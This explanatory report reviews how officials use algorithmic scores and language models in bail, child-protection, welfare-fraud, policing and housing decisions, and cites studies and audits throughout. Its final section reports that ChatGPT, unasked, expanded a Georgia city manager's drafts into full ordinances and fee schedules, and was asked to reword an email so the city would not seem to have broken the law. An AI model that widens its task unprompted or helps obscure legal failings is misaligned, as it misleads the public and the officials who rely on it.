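Judges' own interests can also affect whether they follow a recommendation. In the Kentucky bail study described earlier, Albright suggests that recommendations of leniency changed decisions partly because judges could share the blame for mistakes with the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their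 decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Some defendants therefore probably went to jail because of the date of their hearing, with little benefit to public safety.

### Wrong scores at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to *screen in* the report, meaning a caseworker will investigate the family. The tool uses county records on child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health to predict whether a child will enter care or be the subject of another report. It shows a single score from 1 to 20, based on the highest risk for any child in the report. If the score for entering care is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory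 screen-in". The screener can still decide against an investigation with a supervisor's approval.

Some of the scores were wrong because database queries sometimes returned zeros for facts that the records contained. The tool underestimated the risk in some cases and overestimated it in others, though most scores were close to the correct value. The error let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare screeners' decisions with both the score shown and the correct one. Researchers could not ethically have created such errors on purpose.

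Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent nearly 60% of those with underestimated scores for investigation, but only about 30% of the others. They sent 66% of all reports displayed as mandatory for investigation, but only 57% of those displayed that way by mistake. If they had just followed the displayed score, the percentages in each comparison would have been the same. Investigations also tended to support the screeners' decisions. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores led the county to open a case and offer services, compared with 15% of the others.

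Screeners heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, including facts that had reached the tool as zeros. A screener who took a long history of abuse seriously would therefore correct for a wrong score, even without noticing it was wrong. This protection was incomplete, because screeners still sent more than half of the wrongly labelled reports for investigation. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway, since screeners sent about 45% of all reports for investigation both before and after the tool arrived.

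The tool did change which families they chose. The screen-in rate for reports that met the mandatory threshold rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%, and the share involving families with a case already open rose from 19% to 23%. These increases suggest better choices, but they come from comparing two periods rather than randomly assigned groups. They also don't measure outcomes for children who weren't investigated.

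The screen-in rate fell slightly for black children and rose slightly for white children. Among reports above the mandatory threshold, it rose for both groups, slightly more for white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore found no sign of the unequal overrides seen in Kentucky. Without a control group, they could not tell whether the tool had caused the small changes.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

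A Colorado county tested a similar tool in the trial reported in *Better Together?*. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, they could see a score only for some families, chosen at random. Families reported again stayed in the same group. The score, from 1 to 20, ranked how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's history with child-protection services and did not reflect the new allegation. Workers did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

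The researchers linked the 4,681 children in the trial to hospital records across the state. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
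| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but no single change was statistically significant at the 5% level. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index combining all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes before the trial, but not how to combine them. Several other ways of combining them gave similar results. The trial is therefore good evidence of some benefit, but the size of that benefit is uncertain.

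The teams achieved this by choosing different children among those with similar scores, rather than by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated when the teams could see the scores. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and in 6% when it had not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards when the team had seen the score, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

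Decisions hardly moved towards the score, so that measure alone would have shown almost no influence. The workers' notes suggest how a score can help people who do not follow it. When they had the score, workers wrote more about other children in the home, custody and recent changes in the family. The researchers think the score summarised a long history, so the teams could give more attention to the new allegation. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, such as those where workers had written that something was unclear.

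The score may also have reduced racial disparities. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate black children than others. Teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but these reductions could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant because of a software error.

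The county never let the model decide alone, so the researchers simulated a rule under which the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. They assumed, in the model's favour, that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. Under realistic assumptions about how much investigations help, workers with the score still did slightly better than the model alone, though the difference was not significant. Using the model alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without the score.

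This simulation does not rule out a model that could do better alone. The designers deliberately left the new allegation for the workers to assess, so the model did not use it. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and therefore a low score. A model that also used what the caller said might do better, but the workers would then have less to add.

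### When to use a limited number of overrides

The Colorado teams could depart from the score whenever they wanted, but Homebase workers can override only a limited number of results, so using an override for one tenant may leave none for another. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out mathematically when an official with a limited number of overrides should use one.

In their model, a default rule gives each available place to the neediest household. Another household may benefit more from it, and the caseworker can use an override to give it the place instead. Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the total benefit she can expect with *t* decisions and *k* overrides left. She should use an override now if the gain is at least

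*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

This is the value of having one more override for the remaining decisions.

Suppose an official has two decisions left and one override, and measures gains in months of stable housing. Half the time, the default is the best choice and an override gains nothing. Otherwise, an override gains either two months or ten, with equal probability. If she saves the override for the last decision, she can expect to gain three months on average. She should therefore use it now if it would gain ten months, but not if it would gain two.

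If the possible gains were five and seven months instead, the average would still be 3, but she should use the override at the first opportunity because both gains exceed it. Pokharel and colleagues prove that for many common distributions, how often an official should use overrides depends on the distribution's shape, not on the size of the gains. Measuring in days instead of months multiplies both the gains and the value of waiting by the same number, so it doesn't change when she should use the override. When a few cases matter far more than the rest, officials should save their overrides for those cases.

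This kind of limit makes a tenant's result depend partly on when she applies. At the last decision, an unused override has no value, so the caseworker should use it for any gain. A tenant who would gain two months would be refused in the first case of the example and helped in the second. A city could reduce this problem by letting supervisors grant extra overrides in urgent cases.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the theory with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm, so the researchers reconstructed a typical rule from past placements and counted placements that differed from it as overrides. When the rule pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send the household to a shelter instead if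 more people had recently left transitional housing. Each additional exit from transitional housing in the previous week was associated with about 5% lower odds of such an override (95% confidence interval 2% to 7%).

Overrides of all kinds were also more common on Mondays, with odds 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday (95% confidence interval 7% to 44%). This could be because officials use their overrides early in the week, or because difficult cases had waited over the weekend. The study therefore shows that overrides vary with available places and the day of the week, but not that caseworkers were rationing them as the theory describes. It also does not show whether the overrides left households better off.

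The theory assumes that the caseworker can tell how much a household would gain. If she estimates this as poorly as most of the bail judges estimated risk, she may use her few overrides on the wrong people, although a limit would at least restrict how much harm she could do. A limit is also dangerous when a model makes the same mistake in many cases. If a database error gave 100 families the wrong score, a caseworker with five overrides could help at most five, even if she noticed every mistake.

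### When officials improved on the model

Officials did best when they had relevant information that the model lacked. Allegheny's screeners heard the calls, and Colorado's teams discussed an allegation that the model did not use. But extra information was not enough by itself. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city all received reports with facts that the algorithm left out, and most of them would have done better without using those facts. An agency could therefore tell officials which facts the model leaves out and which of those have helped predict outcomes.

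Officials also need time to use what they know. The Colorado teams spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of reports, and the score helped mainly in these longer discussions. The mid-Atlantic judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. None of these studies varied the time at random, and the Colorado workers also had colleagues to correct them, so it is unclear how much the judges would have benefited from more time.

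The case for feedback is plausible but less direct, because none of the studies tested it. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but can never see that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Learning from this one-sided experience could make judges harsher without making them more accurate, and the weaker judges did react this way to other people's crimes. Judges with more years on the bench did not make better decisions. A court could regularly show judges what happened to everyone they released against the algorithm's advice, including the many who returned to court without incident. For the people they detained, it could show what happened to similar defendants whom more lenient colleagues had released.

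## Models that choose which residents are examined

A bail judge sees every defendant, and Allegheny's screeners heard every call, so they could override low scores as well as high ones. A welfare investigator usually sees only the files that reach the investigations department. If a model picks those files, it affects everyone in the city's records before an official judges any case. Investigators can clear someone the model picked by mistake, but they can't correct a mistaken omission because they never see that person's file.

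Suppose a city pays benefits to two groups, A and B, of 10,000 people each. A model selects 10% of A and 5% of B for investigation. The investigators treat both groups alike and wrongly sanction 4% of the people they examine.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People on benefits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People the model selects | 1,000 | 500 |
| People wrongly sanctioned | 40 | 20 |
| As a share of those examined | 4% | 4% |
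| As a share of the whole group | 0.4% | 0.2% |

For each group, the calculation is

P(wrongly sanctioned) = P(selected) × P(wrongly sanctioned | selected)

An audit of the investigators would find the same error rate for both groups, yet a member of A is twice as likely to be wrongly sanctioned. Investigators who treat the groups equally leave this disparity unchanged. To cancel it, they would have to deliberately treat the groups differently, halving their error rate for the people they examine in A from 4% to 2% while leaving it at 4% for B. Even if they never made a mistake, they would still examine twice as many people in A, and an investigation can itself mean a home visit or a late payment.

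If staff always examine whoever is at the top of the list, the choice of whom to examine is an automated decision, even though an official later decides about the benefit. The selection rates may differ for a good reason, such as twice as many people in group A having broken the rules. But a city can check this only if it knows how common violations are in each group, and most of what it knows about this comes from earlier investigations.

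### How findings become training data

A model that predicts fraud learns from closed investigations, each labeled with whether the investigator found anything. People who were never investigated have no label. This is the selective labels problem again. Once the model starts choosing whom to investigate, its choices determine which labels the next version can learn from.

Suppose a northern and a southern neighbourhood each have 1,000 people on benefits, and 100 people in each have failed to report some income. The city examines 200 people in the north and 100 in the south, chosen at random within each neighbourhood, and finds 20 violations in the north and 10 in the south. A model that learns from recorded violations per resident will estimate the risk at 2% in the north and 1% in the south, although the actual rate is 10% in both. If the city divides next year's 300 investigations in proportion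 to these estimates, it will again examine 200 people in the north and 100 in the south. It will probably find about twice as many violations in the north again, which will seem to confirm the earlier records.

A model that learns only from the people investigated avoids this mistake, because investigators found violations among 10% of them in both places. It can still go wrong if people came to the investigators' attention in different ways. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes this danger in Rotterdam, where the training data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, such as one of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

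Suppose investigators find a violation in 50% of cases that start with a tip and 20% of cases from a theme investigation, for both men and women. If 80 of 100 women came from tips and the rest from theme investigations, investigators find violations in 44 of the women's cases (40 + 4). If only 20 of 100 men came from tips, investigators find violations in 26 of the men's cases (10 + 16). A model trained on these cases rates women as riskier, although men and women who came in by the same route had the same violation rate.

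A city can get labels for people the model would never have picked by checking recipients at random. Rotterdam's random checks found violations of some kind among about 21% of recipients, compared with about half of the people in the training data. The drawback is that a city must investigate people it has no reason to suspect.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam began using a model in 2017 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and about 20 measures of language. The information also included caseworkers' subjective comments, for example on a person's appearance. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), the investigative newsroom that obtained the model, a caseworker's note about low self-esteem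 could count as a reason for suspicion.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used up to nine questions about a person to produce a number, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model combined these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and officials ranked everyone by score. Braun and colleagues report both that the top 10% were selected and that an average of about 1,000 people were selected a year. These figures don't match, since 10% of 30,000 people is 3,000, so the true number of investigations is uncertain.

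Some of the people selected only had to send in documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small mistakes led the city to reduce or stop benefits, or to demand large repayments.

Rotterdam gave the journalists the code and the trained model but refused to release the training data. It then sent them charts in a web file that accidentally included the data, with names removed. Braun and colleagues could therefore test how changing one fact about everyone affected the scores. They made one copy of the data in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, then ran the model on both. They counted a score as high if it was in the top 10% of scores for the training data.

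| First profile | Second profile | How many times as likely the first is to get a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch | Good Dutch | 2.2 |
| Woman | Man | 1.25 |
| Mother with money problems | Man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | More than 5 |

These comparisons show how each fact affected the model's score, but not whether a higher score was undeserved. The journalists had no labels showing who had broken the rules, so they could not check whether women with high scores had done so less often than men with the same scores. Some of the people they invented may also have had combinations of facts that rarely occur in Rotterdam.

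The evidence that the model was inaccurate is stronger. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If this means one and a half times as many violations per investigation, the model would find violations in about 32 of every 100 cases, compared with 21 in a random sample. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is harsher than the city's figure, but either way most people selected would probably have done nothing wrong.

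Age affected the score more than any other factor, with younger people getting higher scores, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample as large as the training data would have included about 880. The city had written code to check whether the model selected too many people of a certain age, gender, district or relationship status, but confirmed that it had not used it.

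Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report from the city's court of audit, found that residents could not see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation to a re-examination. It also warned that low literacy could stand in for other characteristics and bias the results. The city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods.

In its defence, the city said that people on welfare must report changes in their finances or living situation, and that finding a mistake early keeps a resident's debt small. It also said that the model was only one of three ways it chose people, along with random samples and theme investigations. Alderman Richard Moti told the broadcaster VPRO that there was "no bias in both the input and output", according to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit. The city later accepted that the model was biased and that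 its language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background. It had changed which variables the model used four times before putting it on hold in mid-2021.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to an investigator. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening from caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

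Smart Check used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged applications with a score above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

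The city also consulted a council of 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age, but it still opposed the model. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. A more accurate model would not fully answer that objection, because it would still score every applicant.

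#### Four ways to measure bias

In 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of past applications. Experts re-examined those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the original model's results, taken from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
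| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need an investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The first row multiplied by the second gives the third, as in the example of groups A and B. Flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants, but the model flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that a larger share of them would have faced a needless investigation. Amsterdam decided to equalise the third row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

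The city could not equalise every row at once. The figures imply that reviewers judged about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to merit an investigation. If the city required a higher score before flagging a non-Dutch applicant, it would wrongly flag fewer non-Dutch applicants, as intended. But the remaining flags would be for applicants with higher scores, so a smaller share of them would probably be wrong. That share is already below a third, and it would stay near 40% for Dutch applicants, so the gap in the second row would widen.

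The city instead changed how much each past case counted in training, which had a similar result. Among cases that merited an investigation, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for cases that did not merit one. The model then learned a weaker link between facts associated with a non-Western nationality and the need for an investigation.

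Before this change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates. But the gap between them in the proportion of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, for instance.

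#### The pilot and its end

In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the adjusted model, and this time the flags had consequences for applicants. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In the first test it had been more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men.

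Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, since the share of cases meriting an investigation was much higher in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. Some of the change could also be due to chance, because there were so few applications. Neither the city nor the journalists found a clear cause.

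It is also unclear how much the model decided on its own. Lighthouse Reports states that it fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while the Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside it. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes a third arrangement, in which one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application merited an investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff who handled unflagged applications could still refer them for investigation, and so could catch cases the model had missed, which Rotterdam's investigators could not do from a list of high scores. But a caseworker who knows that the model has already checked an application may look at it less carefully.

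The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but the city could not be sure that it did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment and fewer needless investigations among the model's advantages, although the pilot showed neither.

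Amsterdam then returned to screening by caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back was also a decision to accept a biased process. Dropping the model was still reasonable, because it had failed at its main purpose of reducing investigations. The city learned about its caseworkers' bias only because it needed something to compare the model with, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

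### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police received names without clear instructions about what to do with them, whereas welfare investigators have a defined task once they receive a name. The first version of the Strategic Subject List, in 2013, named 426 people whom a model rated as most at risk of involvement in gun violence, based on who had been arrested together. Police headquarters sent the list to district commanders, who chose how to respond.

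In *Predictions put into practice*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this pilot by comparing people on the list with others who had a similar estimated chance of being put on it (propensity score matching). People on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting, and an analysis of homicides across the city found no benefit either. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest this may have been because some officers used the list as a source of leads when they had shootings to solve.

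If so, the list changed whom the police arrested without protecting anyone. Alternatively, people on the list may have been more involved in shootings in ways the police records did not capture, which matching can't rule out. Either way, if a later model were trained on those arrests, they would count as evidence that the first list had been right.

Even when a model predicts violence well, most of the people it flags will not be involved in any. Saunders and colleagues note that a person at "very high risk" of homicide might have a risk of 1% a year. In a list of 426 such people, about four would be involved in a homicide in a year. Boing Boing's *Predictive policing predicts police harassment, not crime* (2016) reproduces a passage in which they also point out that courts had not reviewed the use of predictions to pick people for extra police attention. By contrast, a judge makes bail decisions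 in court.

#### From 426 people to 399,412

Later versions scored everyone arrested in the previous four years. By July 2018 the police had scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The fifth version predicted whether a person would, within 18 months, be a "party to violence", meaning the victim or offender in a shooting. It used the person's age at their latest arrest, the number of times they had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, the trend in their involvement in crime, and their gang affiliation.

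A shooting victim who had never been arrested got no score, because the police had no identification number for such people, while someone arrested for a minor traffic offence did get a score. So the model left out some of the people most obviously in danger, and a commander who worked only from the scores could not have noticed who was missing.

The police used the scores to offer people social services and to help choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. These uses require different information, but the score did not distinguish likely victims from likely offenders. Officers also misunderstood whom it covered. About 16% of people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95%, and an intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was a gang member.

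An arrest counted towards a person's score even if they were later acquitted or never charged. The police visited some people because of their scores, and those people could face harsher charges if arrested again.

All police staff could see the scores, and from March 2015 officers wrote them in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so they could not reflect anything people did, or stopped doing, during that time.

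RAND evaluated only the first version of the list. When the results came out, the police department replied that it was already using the fifth. Neither the department nor RAND had evaluated the second to the fifth versions, so the department had no evidence that they worked. The RAND study is good evidence against the pilot but weaker evidence about the later versions. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil-liberties group, said the police should never have used the scores.

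### New York's reviews of child-protection investigations

New York's child-protection agency uses a model to choose which open investigations its quality assurance unit reviews. The agency opens about 50,000 investigations a year, and the unit has time to review about 3,000, or 6%. On the tenth day of each investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. Each investigation gets the score of its highest-risk child, and the unit reviews the investigations with the highest scores.

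The agency has used the model since May 2018. It trained the current version on about 815,000 observations from investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022. The model uses only the agency's own records, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care.

According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, the only decision about a family that the tool supports is whether to review its case. If reviewers find gaps in documentation or practice, they speak with the field office and check that it has closed them. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. The city labels the tool "informative", which means staff may use or disregard its output as they like.

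Hiding the score prevents anyone from anchoring on the number or citing it as a reason to remove a child. But a reviewer who knows how the unit chooses cases knows that this one ranked near the top, and an investigator who gets a call from the unit may guess as much. If the unit takes the highest-ranked cases, the model determines almost entirely who gets a review, whatever the system is called. About 47,000 investigations a year get no review, and staff who never see the scores can't notice that a particular case should have ranked higher.

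The effect on families is harder to determine. A review could lead an investigator to interview an overlooked witness, which might protect a child or clear a parent. It could also make an investigator more cautious and prolong a case that would otherwise have closed. The inventory does not report how often reviews change what happens to a family, or whether the model's errors differ between groups.

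According to Braun and colleagues, human rights groups object to such predictive models because they can bring scrutiny to people who have done nothing suspicious and can't get a meaningful explanation. The first objection is weaker here because these families are already under investigation. The second still applies, since a family can hardly contest a score that even its caseworker can't see. The feedback problem also applies, because earlier investigations raise the chance of selection in a model that learns from them. If closer review leads staff to substantiate more allegations, the next version will learn from those too.

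The city could measure some of this by comparing families just above and just below the cut-off for review. It could also use a few hundred of the 3,000 reviews for randomly chosen cases, to see whether reviewers find as many problems in cases the model ranks low. Each random review would, however, replace one for a child with a higher predicted risk.

### When selection brings help instead of scrutiny

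The same agency has 100 housing vouchers for families who receive its prevention services, which are meant to keep children safely at home. Since April 2023, a model has ranked these families each month by how likely they are to apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within 12 months. A service provider then meets with a family to assess its housing needs and offers vouchers based on that assessment. The agency says the ranking is only one of several ways to find eligible families.

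Complaints will reveal few of the errors in selecting families for help, even if those errors are common. A family that wrongly misses out on a voucher may never learn that there was one, whereas a family wrongly investigated for fraud knows that something has happened and can complain. The provider can decide that a highly ranked family doesn't need a voucher, but it holds no meeting where it could learn that a family nobody put forward does need one.

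Such omissions are quite likely here because the model uses only child-welfare records. Two families with the same history of investigations and foster care can get similar scores even if one has just received an eviction notice. The agency's other ways of finding families matter most for families like the one facing eviction, but the inventory does not describe those methods or give the number of vouchers that went to families the model had ranked low.

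In February 2025 the agency began to rank families, about 100 days into their prevention services, by their risk of another investigation that finds credible evidence of abuse or neglect. Senior staff use the ranking to decide which families' planning meetings an agency specialist should attend. The specialist may arrange better support, but the family may experience the specialist's presence as surveillance.

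#### What happens when there are fewer vouchers

Ranking also affects how a shortage falls on different people. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways to share out a scarce resource. *Hierarchical prioritisation* serves everyone in the highest category before moving to the next. In the category where the resource runs out, each person has an equal chance of

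(*B* − *H*) / *n*

where *B* is the number of places, *H* is the number of people in higher categories and *n* is the number in this one. Everyone above this category gets a place and everyone below it gets nothing. *Weighted prioritisation* gives each category a fixed share of the places, *w*, so a person's chance is *wB* / *n*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a city has 60 families at high risk of homelessness, 200 at medium risk and 700 at low risk. Under the weighted rule, it reserves 50% of its vouchers for the high-risk families, 30% for the medium-risk ones and 20% for the low-risk ones. The table shows each family's chance of a voucher.

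| | Hierarchical, 100 vouchers | Hierarchical, 50 vouchers | Weighted, 100 vouchers | Weighted, 50 vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100% | 83% | 83% | 42% |
| Medium risk | 20% | 0% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Low risk | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

When the city halves the number of vouchers, the strict ranking takes every voucher away from the medium-risk families and far fewer from the high-risk families. The weighted rule halves everybody's chance. It still gives every category some chance, but with 100 vouchers it leaves ten of the 60 high-risk families without one, although the city has enough for all of them. That is a serious drawback if the categories are accurate, but if the model has put many families in the wrong category, the weighted rule at least gives them some chance.

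Moon and Guha focus mainly on groups that cut across the categories, such as refugees. They show that a small gap in percentage points can hide a large relative gap. If 40% of one group and 1% of another receive housing, the gap is 39 points and the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. If both rates rise by one point, the gap is still 39 points, but the first group is only about 20 times as likely. An official who tracks only the gap in points would see no change, even though the second group's chance of getting housing has doubled.

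Shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024 illustrate this. If the city gave families priority over single adults and had housing for 5% of people in shelters, 5.5% of refugees would get housing, compared with 4.4% of others, because refugees more often live in families. A refugee would be about 26% more likely to get housing, although refugee status is not part of the rule. If the city instead gave families a weight of 70% and single adults 30%, the relative gap would be 13%.

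This is a calculation with invented rules, not a study of how the city allocates housing. Moon and Guha warn that strict ranking can produce "explosive" relative gaps as resources shrink, but in their example the gap stops growing once only families, the top category, receive housing. After that, its size depends on how many members of each group are in that category. The gap becomes extreme only if one group is almost absent from the top category, so a city should check who is in it before cutting the number of places.

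New York could check its voucher ranking for missed families more easily than a welfare office can check for missed fraud, because the city runs shelters and can see which families enter them. After a year, it could look up where those families had ranked and whether anyone had considered them for a voucher. It would have to treat families who received vouchers separately, since a family that avoided a shelter because of a voucher can look like one that was never at risk. If the next model were trained on those families as though they had received no help, it could rank similar families lower.

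## Documents drafted by language models and signed by officials

A caseworker who receives a score still has to decide what to do about it and write down why. A language model, which generates text in response to an instruction (a *prompt*), can do much of that work for her. It can select facts from the notes of a home visit, supply reasons for refusing help and write the letter. The caseworker can then approve a complete decision without first reaching her own.

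Suppose the notes mention an eviction notice, a sister with a spare room and a job that ends next month. A summary that omits the job makes the sister's room look like a solution. Every statement in the summary is true, and it contains no recommendation for the caseworker to override. A reader who takes it at face value will assume that the rest of the file is unremarkable, like the naive reader in Guo and Spiess's analysis of highlighted facts. A language model can also reword the facts it includes. Changing the sister's spare room to "has family support" adds a judgment that the caseworker might not have made.

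A draft's influence on the official who signs it is hard to measure because the draft contains no number to compare with the outcome. A researcher could count how many of its sentences remain in the signed version, but this has the same weakness as the agreement rate. The official might have written similar sentences anyway, and a thoroughly rewritten letter can still rest on the facts the model selected. A city could still measure the influence with a randomised trial that gives some caseworkers a summary and others the full notes, then compares how many families each group helps. Someone would have to read the letters to find out whether the reasons had changed too.

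### Ordinances and policies in Kingsland, Georgia

The most detailed record of an official drafting with a language model comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people. Lee Spell, its city manager since 2014, gave the reporter Steven Hsieh all 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh reports in *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026) that he had sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Kingsland's record alone can't show how common such drafting is.

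In December 2025, Spell heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for data centres. He found rules proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the final document, including the standards for noise and water. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026, after one member praised the work and said they did not know who had done it.

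According to Hampton (2026), in *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'*, the ordinance restricted large data centres to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. It also let the city manager waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. The city manager, who submitted the text, would thus have gained discretion over individual applications.

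Georgia law requires a public hearing before a zoning decision, and Kingsland did not hold one. Spell learned of this in April at a meeting with an environmental group. Later that day, while working on an email to the group, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". He maintains that the ordinance may not have needed a hearing. ChatGPT did not prevent the city from holding a hearing, but a lawyer drafting the ordinance might have pointed out the requirement. Spell often does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer.

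By then a businessman had asked the city to rezone land for an industrial park that could include data centres, but he later withdrew the request. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that in May the city published a notice in which Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The notice proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days and accepting no data-centre applications in the meantime. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

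When Spell worked on rules about backflow, which is water flowing from a building back into the public supply, ChatGPT offered, without being asked, to expand a draft into a full ordinance, add a schedule of fees and write a guide for staff. Hampton reports that Spell answered "yes" each time, and that the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. The water superintendent later told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge. Anyone who owed it would pay $250 over ten years instead of $25.

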